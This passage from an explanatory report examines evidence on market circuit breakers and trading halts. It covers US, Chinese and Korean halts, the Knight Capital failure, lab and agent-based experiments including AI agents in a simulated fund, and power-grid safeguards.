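But the inquiry could establish only the order of events, not what would have happened if trading had continued. Prices had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have started buying within seconds even without the halt. Prices fell faster after the 30-minute halt in 1997 and recovered after the five-second halt in 2010. This doesn't show that short halts work and long ones fail, because the falls also had different causes. In 1997 investors were reacting to bad news about company profits, while in 2010 buyers had temporarily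 withdrawn.

The SEC and CFTC each studied the Dow's 6.91 percent fall on October 13, 1989, and reached opposing conclusions from essentially the same data, according to *SEC And CFTC Reports Clash Over October's Black Friday* in the trade publication WatersTechnology. *Assessment of SEC and CFTC Studies* (1990), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the two studies and listed a variety of conclusions about automated trading and circuit breakers. The regulators worked together on the 2010 crash, which avoided a public dispute but did not supply the missing comparison. Their findings also did not cover spoofing, the placing of orders that a trader means to cancel, which prosecutors later linked to trading on the day of the crash.

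### Price bands and market-wide halts

The SEC told Congress within two weeks of the 2010 crash that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. These began that June, before the final findings were published. Trading in a covered stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A pause came only after the bad trade had happened, so a single typing mistake could stop trading in a healthy company's shares.

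Since 2013 the exchanges have used a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades at prices outside a set band. A computer sets each share's band around its average price over the last five minutes. The band extends 5 percent on either side for most large companies and 10 percent for most others, and it is wider for very cheap shares and for some shares near the end of the day.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100. No trade can take place below $95 or above $105. If sellers push the lowest asking price down to $95, trading in the share stops for five minutes on every exchange unless buyers take those shares or the sellers withdraw within 15 seconds. Prices can still fall a long way, but only in steps, because the band moves down as the average does. An order to sell at any price can no longer be filled at a one-cent quote, and the SEC also banned such stub quotes.

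The market-wide thresholds became tighter in 2013. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, according to *Black Monday Anniversary* (Schaeffer's Research, 2017). Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so the market can close normally, as traders had wanted in 1997. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The 7 percent threshold first halted trading in March 2020.

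On May 6, 2010, the Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest, just short of the 10 percent threshold for a halt, and reaching that threshold after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. The S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent, so today's 7 percent threshold would have triggered a 15-minute halt. That halt would have begun when prices were already close to their lowest and lasted almost as long as the crash and recovery together. The market closed after a fall of close to 7 percent in 1997, and every trader the SEC interviewed thought closing was a mistake. A shorter halt that lets the day finish normally addresses part of that complaint. Neither inquiry could settle whether 7 percent is the right figure.

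### Checks at the broker, and Knight Capital

All these rules are triggered by prices, so they take effect only after orders have reached the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it goes out if it would exceed a set credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

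Knight Capital was one of the largest American brokers, handling about a tenth of all trading in listed shares. In July 2012 its staff installed code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server the technician missed, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

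The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Programmers moved the counter in 2005 and did not test the function again. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the eighth server therefore began sending orders and did not stop when customers' orders were filled. It had 212 customer orders to fill, but in about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was making nearly 1,500 trades a second, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

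Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Knight's staff made things worse while trying to fix them. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system from the market, so it kept trading while they looked for the fault.

Market-wide halts could not have caught this. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so its effects on the index largely cancelled out. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the single-stock pauses then in force did not operate in the first 15 minutes of the day, and for many smaller companies they required a move of at least 30 percent. A halt would also have stopped everyone else from trading those shares,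 when only Knight needed to stop.

The pre-trade rule was already in force, and Knight's managers believed they complied with it. Their compliance review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but it did not cover what would happen if the order system itself failed. Knight's $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up was not connected to anything that could stop an order. A monitoring screen showed the growing position, but it gave no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

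The engineering blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) argued that the SEC's order "cannot, and should not" serve as a post-mortem, the report in which engineers explain how a failure came about. The SEC's purpose was to establish which rules Knight had broken, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The objection is strongest against the SEC's statements about what might have saved the firm. For example, the SEC wrote that 97 automatic e-mails sent before the market opened could have led staff to the fault. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and they look like a warning mainly in hindsight.

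The SEC's point about the missing automatic limit relies much less on hindsight. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second, whatever had caused them.

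## What statistical studies of trading halts show

The inquiries into the 1987 and 2010 crashes established the order of events around each halt, but they could not show how prices would have moved if trading had continued. Statistical studies try to estimate this. This is difficult mainly because halts happen only on extreme days, so researchers must compare each halt with a hypothetical day without one.

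The simplest method compares the minutes before a halt with the minutes after it, which overstates the benefit of halts. Suppose a share's price normally swings by 0.2 percent in ten minutes, and its exchange stops trading after a swing of 1 percent. Many bursts of that size die down by themselves, so the ten minutes after a halt will usually look calmer even if the halt did nothing. A magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the price nears the threshold, would add to the error. The halt rule itself would then make the last minutes before the halt worse, so the minutes afterwards would look better by comparison.

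Comparing halted shares with similar shares that kept trading avoids much of this problem. Researchers can sometimes make that comparison for halts in single shares, but not for a market-wide halt, which stops every share at once.

### The four American halts of March 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below the previous day's close on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

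| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halt on March 16 began one second after the market opened. Most companies in the index had not yet completed their opening auctions, which match the orders that build up overnight and set each stock's first price of the day. The working group decided against preventing such early halts, partly because about as many shares traded in the auctions that reopened the market that day as in a normal opening in January.

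The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". It measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. It then compared the four halt days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between February 24 and May 1. Volatility was higher on the halt days but subsided soon after trading reopened. Shares in all S&P 500 companies were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

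The exchanges operate the halts and write the rules for them, so the group was judging its own members' work. Its advisers came from large investment and trading firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Virtu. It recommended making the pilot rules permanent without change. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, but its summary is more favorable than its analysis. In the analysis, volatility settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring, and only exchange-traded funds came back close to January's level. Yet the group concluded that volatility in general had settled at levels similar to January's.

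The group also rejected a magnet effect. It argued that neither threshold seemed to attract prices, since the index fell well past 7 percent after trading resumed and stopped short of the next threshold at 13 percent. But a magnet effect operates before a halt, and on three of the days there was hardly any regular trading before the halt. Index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5 percent before the stock market opened. March 18 was the only day when share prices approached the threshold during regular trading.

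By the group's count, the S&P 500 had fallen by 6 percent or more on only five days since the introduction of Limit Up-Limit Down. Four of them were the halt days. The fifth was March 11, when the index was down 6.07 percent at its lowest and no halt followed. A study comparing halts with near misses under the current rules would therefore have only one near miss to use.

The halts did not stop trading in every market at once. Chicago's futures exchange heard of each halt on a conference call and then had to stop trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. The futures exchange later agreed that after a halt it would reopen five minutes before the stock market, so that futures prices could give investors some idea of what shares were worth.

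*Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), by Pedro Gurrola-Perez and colleagues at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, was equally favorable. Using detailed records of trades and quotes, they found that after the March 2020 halts share prices stabilized, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. Traders also held back from aggressive orders just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation's chief executive said the results showed that the American halts were "designed adequately". The federation's members run such halts worldwide, so they too have an interest in the result.

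The study sampled companies near the S&P 500 cutoff, some just inside the index and some just outside. The two groups behaved much the same, but trading in both had been halted, so this comparison shows only that index membership made no difference. The evidence that halts help comes from comparing the same shares before and after a halt. However, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

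*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the same four halts with a difference-in-differences design, which measures the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Each halt in March 2020 stopped trading in every American share at once, so any comparison group has to come from somewhere else, such as other days, and the reliability of the estimate depends on that choice.

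This study found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Overall, the study concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market, despite making conditions worse at first.

Most of these results are compatible. Trading may be rougher for the first few minutes after a halt than it would have been without one, but still settle down over the next hour. The increase in buying of badly hit shares fits Greenwald and Stein's argument that a pause gives buyers time to arrive. But the studies disagree about the cost of trading after halts, and the favorable findings on volatility come mostly from before-and-after comparisons.

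### Halts in single shares

Halts in single shares are much more common, so researchers have larger samples. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, followed 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments on European trading venues from April to December 2016. They counted 8,896 halts in 3,360 of these instruments. On most venues, halts lasted about four minutes on average. There were 44 halts in shares on a typical day and more than 1,000 on the day after the UK voted to leave the European Union.

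The researchers compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it. On most days, volatility was lower after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which made trading more expensive.

To get clean ten-minute windows, Guillaumie and colleagues removed any halt within ten minutes of another in the same instrument, and any halt in the first or last 15 minutes of the day. That left 4,250 halts. They acknowledged that the repeated halts they removed were the clearest cases of market stress, when a halt may be most needed. Their main result therefore describes milder episodes, in which volatility might have fallen without a halt. They worked for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, which writes guidelines on halts, but they published the paper as their own views.

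They also found that when a share's home exchange halted it, trading in the share shrank drastically on other venues, even though those venues could carry on. During these short halts, investors mostly waited for the home exchange to set a new price, whereas the Brady Commission had expected selling to move to whichever market stayed open.

A study by Brogaard and Roshak, which Guillaumie and colleagues summarize, has a stronger design. After the 2010 crash, the SEC introduced trading pauses for American shares in stages, so for a while the rule covered only some large companies. Brogaard and Roshak compared extreme price movements in shares with and without the rule. They looked at prices approaching the limit as well as prices after a pause, so a magnet effect would have shown up as worse price movements in the shares with the rule.

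Extreme movements were rarer and smaller in shares subject to the pause rule than in untreated shares. The study's explanation is that investors with better information hold back as the price nears the limit, because a pause would stop them from profiting from what they know. This is probably the best evidence that a halt rule can reduce extreme movements without necessarily stopping trading often. However, it applies to pauses in single shares, and the rule may also have affected the untreated shares, since they were in the same market.

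Halts can also affect shares that keep trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halting a share did not necessarily improve trading in that share, but did help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when the market was falling. In Perrow's terms, this is evidence of looser coupling, which a study of the halted share alone would have missed.

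Other studies have identified problems with halts. Cui and Gozluklu (2016) found that halts were often linked to strategies in which traders buy one share and sell another, and that these strategies could pass the disturbance on to shares that were still trading. Moise (2023) reported that American single-share halts during the pandemic interfered with trading and fragmented the market when it was already under stress.

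### The dispute over the magnet effect

Researchers who test for a magnet effect usually look for faster selling or withdrawn buy orders near the threshold. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 such studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not.

Studies disagree about whether there is a magnet effect even when they use data from within the trading day, which is better suited than daily closing prices to detecting a rush that may last only minutes. Of the 21 studies with such data, 14 found the effect, as did a similar proportion of those with only daily data (7 of 12).

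Differences between the rules explain some of the disagreement. Many of the studies that found an effect come from Asian and Middle Eastern markets that set a daily price limit on each share. A trader who cannot sell at the limit may be stuck until the next day. In Europe, a short interruption leads to an auction within minutes, so traders have less reason to fear being stuck. The model by Chen and colleagues also predicts this difference, since its traders sell early only because the halt will lock them in. Sifat and Mohamad also found less support for the effect in futures markets, where a trader shut out of one contract can often trade a similar one.

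*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) tested whether the thresholds that trigger European-type halts attract prices. It examined 3,271 short interruptions between 2011 and 2015 on two major venues, one German and one Spanish. Trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all gradually fell as prices approached the threshold, whereas a magnet effect should have made trading faster and more aggressive. When a share was dropping towards the limit, its price even began to recover.

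Clapham's results were the same whether or not the exchange published the limit, and the amount of high-frequency trading made no difference either. Traders cannot rush to trade before prices reach a limit they do not know, so if publication had drawn prices towards the limit, results should have been worse for published limits.

On October 27, 1997, two halts stopped trading in the United States, and the second closed the market for the rest of the day. Goldstein and Kavajecz examined the orders themselves and found that traders cancelled an unusually large number of buy orders in the nine minutes before the Dow first came close to the 350-point threshold. They also found that traders were slow to put their orders back the next day, so the halts reduced trading even after they had ended. This evidence still comes from a single day, but cancelled buy orders are a more direct sign of fear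 than falling prices.

### China, January 2016

China's market-wide trading halts are the best-known failure. The regulator introduced them after a crash the year before erased about $5 trillion in share value. A 5 percent fall triggered the first halt and a 7 percent fall closed the market, so after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop everyone from trading for the rest of the day.

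China's stock market closed early on two of the first four trading days of 2016, January 4 and 7, and was open for only 30 minutes on January 7. The CSI 300, the large-company index whose falls triggered the halts, rose 2 percent the day after the regulator suspended the rule, but one day's rise is not enough to show that the halts had caused the falls.

Researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. Hao (2016) used a difference-in-differences design and found none. Wong and colleagues (2020) found one, using a statistical model in which volatility depends on recent volatility. Such a model forecasts how much prices should have moved, so researchers can check whether they moved more than that near the threshold. Both studies used intraday data.

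Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019) used records of the orders waiting in the market and found, according to Sifat and Mohamad, that the halts failed to reduce selling pressure, slow the fall or lower volatility. In individual shares, the balance between buyers and sellers worsened as the halt approached.

These studies all depend on two days, so adding more trades from those days shows more clearly what traders did but doesn't add a comparison. Researchers differ in their estimates of how the market would have behaved without the rule. The market was already in trouble, and traders had no experience of the new halts. The order records support the view that the rule made things worse, and the rule threatened a long closure close to where prices already were, which is dangerous according to the models. But nobody can say how much of the fall the rule caused.

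### South Korea, 2026

South Korea had far more halts in 2026 than the United States had in 2020. Trading in all shares on the main market stops for 20 minutes if its index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 percent below the previous day's close for one minute. During the halt, investors can cancel orders but not place new ones. Normal trading resumes after a ten-minute auction. A fall of 15 percent triggers another halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

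Press counts of the year's halts differ by one from late July onwards. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) counted the July 28 halt as the eighth. The July 29 halt would then be the ninth, but the Yonhap news agency's English service called it the eighth in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The English service called the November 6 halt the tenth, while Yonhap's Korean report, in 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*, called it the eleventh of the year and the seventeenth in the market's history.

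The correct count of Kospi circuit-breaker halts in 2026, through November 6, is eleven. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) lists the July 7 halt as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever. Five more followed, on July 13, 28 and 29, October 15 and November 6, which brings the totals to eleven for the year and seventeen overall. The market had therefore halted only six times before 2026.

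The exchange also has a halt, called a sidecar, that applies only to program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. If the main index future is down at least 5 percent for one minute, the exchange holds program sell orders for five minutes. An equally sharp rise stops program buying, as it did on October 28, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). The exchange activated the sell-side sidecar on two consecutive trading days in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

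The sidecar resembles a brake that slows an AI agent but lets people keep working, so it would be useful to know whether it prevents larger halts. A list of full halts cannot show how often it does, because the list leaves out every day on which holding back the programs for five minutes might have been enough. The list does include July 7, July 28 and October 15, when the exchange held program sell orders in the morning and still had to stop the whole market later that day.

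The days with full halts are hard to interpret too. On November 6 trading stopped at 9:03 a.m. with the KOSPI at 4,924.61, down 8.52 percent. The index never fell more than 0.3 percent below that level and closed at 5,059.65, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. On October 15 it closed 0.5 percent above the level at which trading had stopped. The index did better after these halts than the U.S. market did after its halts on March 9, 12 and 16, 2020, but the Korean government also held an emergency meeting on November 6, which may have contributed more to the recovery than the halt did. The July 28 halt did not prevent another 8 percent fall the next day.

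Falls in just two companies' shares could also trigger a market-wide halt. SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics make up more than half of the KOSPI by weight. If they made up exactly half and both fell 16 percent while other prices stayed the same, the index would fall 8 percent and trading would stop in every share on the main market. Halting only those two shares would let the others keep trading, although investors who needed cash might then sell the others instead.

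Earlier research on Korea gives only limited guidance. Du and colleagues found a magnet effect in trading data from 1998 and 1999. Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that halts measured against a share's most recent price helped prices to settle, while halts measured against an older reference price did little. The market-wide halt uses an older reference price, the previous day's close. Because there were eleven of these halts in a year, researchers could now compare them with days on which the KOSPI fell almost 8 percent without a halt, which is hardly possible with the American data.

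## Laboratory and simulated markets with halts

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt rule, which no exchange can do with a real trading day. They also decide what a share is worth and who knows it, so they can measure how far prices stray from that value as well as how much they move. The drawback is that the traders are usually a few students playing for small sums, or computer programs.

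### Students trading under three rules

Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, ran nine markets of eight traders each. Nearly all 72 traders were master's students at Georgia Tech, who earned about $30 for two hours. They traded certificates that paid a dividend at the end of each of three periods, about $15 in total. Each period lasted three minutes. Before the second period, two traders in each market received a private hint about the remaining dividends.

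Three markets had no halts. In three others a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market until the next period. In the first period, for example, a trade priced 5 to 10 percent away from $15 had a 50 percent chance of stopping the market, and a trade further away had a 90 percent chance. An experimenter drew a card to decide, which imitated real market-wide rules, where a halt depends on the whole market rather than the one share a person is trading.

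Prices strayed from the right value by about the same amount under all three rules. Private information had a much larger effect. In the second period, when two traders knew more than the rest, prices were off by 21 percent on average, compared with 6 percent in the first period and 11 percent in the third. Neither kind of stop significantly changed what traders earned.

Halts may still have slowed the spread of information. The last price of the second period was consistent with the private hint in 17 of 18 cases without halts, 14 of 18 with temporary halts and 12 of 18 with closures. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so Ackert and colleagues did not count them as an effect. But the experiment had only three markets per rule, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

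Ackert and colleagues concluded that traders hurried when a closure looked likely. While the market was open, they averaged one trade every 23 seconds under the closure rule and one every 32 seconds under the other two rules.

That gap depends on how the averages are taken. Markets with the closure rule averaged 2.78 trades and 88 seconds of trading per period, which is also one trade every 32 seconds. The difference appears only when the trading rate is calculated for each period and then averaged, which gives a period that closes after one trade in its first ten seconds the same weight as a full three minutes of trading. Some of those short periods may reflect haste, and in others an ordinary early trade may have closed the market. Ackert and colleagues reported that their conclusion held when they counted only the trades before each period's first halt, which partly answers the objection.

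The traders' comments are clearer evidence of haste. One in a closure market "tried to get that first trade in ASAP", and another said the possibility of an interruption "made me aggressive". Nobody in the temporary-halt markets reported trading earlier because of the rule, and several said the halt gave them time to think. These comments fit the model by Chen and colleagues, in which traders sell early because they fear being locked in.

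### Halts when there may be nothing to know

In the first experiment some traders always had private information, so large price moves were often justified. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002) tested halts in markets where a price move might not reflect private information. Another 72 students traded in nine markets, each with 15 periods of four minutes. In each period there was a 50 percent chance that two of the eight traders knew the dividend. Traders without this information knew only that the dividend averaged $5.

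When nobody had private information, the price should have stayed at $5, so any move big enough to trigger a halt was unjustified. If halts calm such moves, they should have done so here. The table shows the later periods without private information, when the traders had some experience.

| Rule | Average error of the last price | Trades at least 10 percent from $5 |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 2.9% | 5 of 103 |
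| Market closure | 6.0% | 8 of 75 |
| Temporary halt | 12.6% | 46 of 88 |

Temporary halts made prices worse. In the temporary-halt markets, trading stopped in nine of the 24 periods without private information. In seven of those nine, the price then moved further from $5 or stayed close to where it had been when trading stopped. Ackert and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the pause gave traders time to dwell on unimportant details and persuade themselves that somebody had private information.

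Another explanation is that the rule itself may have made a mistaken price look normal. After a temporary halt, the experimenters measured the next price move from the last price before the halt instead of from $5. If trading stopped at $5.60, the price could reach nearly $6.16 before another halt became possible.

The evidence is also weaker than the trade counts suggest. The 88 trades under the temporary-halt rule came from only three groups of students, and one group's mistaken belief can produce many bad trades. When Ackert and colleagues compared whole markets, the difference between temporary halts and no interruption narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the early periods, the markets with temporary halts were the most accurate. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a short pause calms mistaken trading, but less reason to believe that it generally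 makes things worse.

When some traders had private information, halts did not stop prices from moving towards the right value. Ackert and colleagues concluded that halts served no useful purpose in their markets.

### When a pause brings news

In both of these experiments, traders received no new outside information during a halt. Magnani and Munro designed a market in which information kept arriving while trading was stopped. They recruited 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who played 55 rounds in groups of four. Each player began a round with one share and decided only when, if ever, to sell it. The first seller received 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2.

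Rounds ended at random, after 32 seconds on average. In half of them, anyone still holding a share received 20 points. In the other half, the computer bought the remaining shares in a forced sale, at whatever prices were left. Every four seconds, all the players saw the same signal about which ending was coming. The signal was right 67.5 percent of the time in some sessions and 53 percent in others.

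The group did best if everyone kept their shares. If a forced sale was as likely as not, a player who kept the share while the other three sold could expect 11 points (half of 20 plus half of 2), compared with 8 points for selling first. A player who cared only about the average result should not have sold until the chance of a forced sale reached about 67 percent. In sessions without halts, the first sale came, on average, when that chance was about 58 percent with good signals and 52 percent with poor ones. Magnani and Munro thought that dislike of risk might explain some of this early selling.

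In sessions with halts, selling stopped for ten seconds if a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first, which left time for two more signals. When signals were good, halts raised the players' combined result by 6.7 percent of the maximum possible. When signals were poor, halts lowered it by 5.6 percent, and the first sale came about three seconds earlier. In the second half of the sessions, the benefit with good signals persisted, but the harm with poor signals shrank and was no longer statistically clear, so inexperience may explain part of the harm.

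How long a pause must be to help players depends on the quality of their signals. To be about 90 percent sure which ending is coming, a player needs three more signals pointing one way than the other if the signals are good, and 18 more if they are poor. On average, a lead of three takes about nine signals, or 35 seconds, and a lead of 18 takes about 300 signals, or 20 minutes. A ten-second halt therefore covers a useful part of the wait when signals are good, but almost none of it when they are poor.

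Bad news can also arrive during a halt. In one round, the chance of a forced sale rose above 95 percent while selling was stopped, and two players sold as soon as it resumed. Without the halt, they would probably have sold further apart in time. Magnani and Munro's measure of the players' results does not include any harm from this bunching, because every share was eventually sold in rounds that ended badly.

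In this market a computer bought every share at prices fixed in advance, so there were no other buyers who could return after a halt. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a pause gives sellers time to learn, but it does not test Greenwald and Stein's argument that buyers need time to arrive and a pause provides it.

### Programmed traders

Researchers can also replace the students with software. In an agent-based model, many programmed traders follow simple rules, and their orders set the price. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, first examined nine market halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster as they approached the limit, and traders behaved increasingly alike, which suggests a magnet effect. They then built an agent-based model with price limits that reproduced these patterns.

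However, in most of the nine cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable just before the limit was reached, whereas Chen and colleagues' model predicts more trading and much higher volatility. The two studies use the same name for partly different behavior. Reproducing a pattern in an agent-based model shows only that the model's rules could have produced it, since other rules might do so equally well.

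*Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, describes a second agent-based model, with several shares and a halt based on an index. Tighter thresholds caused more halts. Halts also became more likely when traders paid more attention to the index. This is an example of tight coupling, because a fall in a few shares lowers the index, which then affects how people trade all the others.

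### AI agents deciding whether to leave a fund

The programmed traders in these models follow rules that a researcher wrote. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, instead studied AI agents that worked out for themselves what to do. Its simulated investment fund had 50 investors. Thirty were AI agents that chose whether to withdraw their money or stay, and the other 20 always stayed.

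An agent that withdrew received 1. To pay this, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal left less for everyone else. Money left in the fund grew according to the strength of its investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.7, an agent that stayed received 1.4 if nobody withdrew. If the other 29 agents withdrew, the remaining 21 investors shared 13.75 of the original 50, and an agent that stayed received about 0.92. At this strength, an agent therefore did best by copying the others. Below a strength of 0.5 all agents should withdraw, and above about 0.77 all should stay.

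Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each agent kept a table of how much it expected to earn by withdrawing or staying at each level of strength. After every attempt, it moved its estimate for that choice a tenth of the way towards what it had just earned. The agents practiced for 500,000 rounds and chose at random less often over time.

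The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of the 30 agents was a separate copy that read the rules, reasoned in writing and answered once, without practice or contact with the others.

Both the Q-learning agents and the language models withdrew when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In between, the Q-learning agents all switched at the same level of strength, while some language models withdrew and others stayed.

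Anand and colleagues then changed how the fund paid out. At a strength of 0.7, staying now paid the full return 70 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average payout was unchanged. The language models calculated the average and behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents began to withdraw together even when the fund was strong.

The reason is how Q-learning agents learn. Suppose an agent values staying at 1.4. Each time staying pays nothing, the agent lowers that value by a tenth, so four such results in a row reduce it to 0.92, less than the 1 it gets for withdrawing. From then on the agent withdraws unless it chooses at random, so it seldom finds out that staying usually pays more. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The agent's withdrawals also make staying less profitable for the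 others. Unlike collusion among trading algorithms, this coordination made every agent worse off.

The language models had the same instructions but made different choices because each predicted the others' behavior differently. When Anand and colleagues gave each one a slightly different, inexact estimate of the fund's strength, their choices became more alike. The Q-learning agents still withdrew too often. These results come from one language model and a simple one-time choice, so other models might behave differently.

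### What a pause could do for AI agents

In a summary of this work, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues suggested that circuit breakers might help curb excessive withdrawals, but they did not test one. The two kinds of agent would probably respond to a halt differently. A Q-learning agent that has finished training has the same table after a pause as before it, so it would go back to withdrawing unless people used the pause to correct it or take over its decisions. A language model could change its answer if it received new information before it resumed. That information would have to give the agents some reason to expect the same behavior from each other, since telling them all the fund's exact strength had left them divided.

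The student experiments may be more informative about the people who supervise AI agents than about the agents. Like the students, an operator who stops an agent has to decide from incomplete evidence whether something is wrong. A short pause may be enough if the records are clear. If they are ambiguous, the operator may need much longer, or may become confident in a mistaken explanation during the pause, as the students with temporary halts seem to have done.

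Researchers have begun to build simulated markets in which language models trade, including the one in *Machine Spirits* (2026). In a market designed by Lopez (2025), the models are too slow to trade continuously, so the software collects all the orders in a round and executes them together at the end. Trading a second earlier within a round brings no advantage, so such a market is poorly suited to detecting a magnet effect.

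The fund game would be a better place to start, once researchers let the agents make repeated decisions. Testing 30 language-model agents at 25 levels of strength, three times each, takes 2,250 answers from the model for each decision. At that scale, researchers could compare many lengths of halt and many kinds of news, whereas the two experiments by Ackert and colleagues had only three markets for each rule.

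## Power grids: reserves, load shedding and islanding in real failures

Engineers can simulate a power grid from physical laws, so after a blackout they can reconstruct the minutes before the collapse, add a buffer that the real grid lacked and see whether the collapse still happens. Their conclusions about what would have happened therefore deserve more trust than those of the inquiries into the 1987 and 2010 market crashes, though they still depend on good records.

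### The layers, from fastest to slowest

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. Their generators spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators carry more load and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole grid. If it falls far enough, more power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and the shortage grows.

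Inertia acts first. When the grid's frequency falls, the rotors of large power stations, which weigh many tons, slow down and pass some of their energy to the grid. This happens immediately and needs no signal, but it only slows the fall.

Automatic reserves start within seconds. Some power stations run below full output so that their governors can let in more steam, gas or water when the frequency drops. Batteries can respond faster. Operators normally keep enough reserve to replace the largest plant or connection they could lose at once, because the N-1 criterion, a planning rule, requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component.

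If the reserves are too small or too slow, load shedding deliberately cuts off some demand so that the rest of the system keeps running. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls below set thresholds. Operators can also order outages, usually rotating them between districts, but this takes minutes.

Islanding partitions a grid into separate areas. Relays disconnect the lines between two areas whose generators have fallen out of step. This can happen in a fraction of a second, so islanding does not always come after reserves and load shedding. An island keeps running only if its own power stations can roughly match its demand.

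Planners prepare for shortages years ahead using the reserve margin, which is capacity minus peak demand, divided by peak demand. A region with 115,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity and a peak demand of 100,000 MW has a margin of 15 percent. Plants that rarely run earn little, so competitive markets tend to build too few of them. The margin also counts some plants that may not run during a shortage.

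### Why nobody can approve the cuts

Engineers estimate how fast the frequency starts to fall as ΔP × f0 / (2 × H × S). ΔP is the power shortage, f0 is the normal frequency and S is the total rated capacity of the running generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output.

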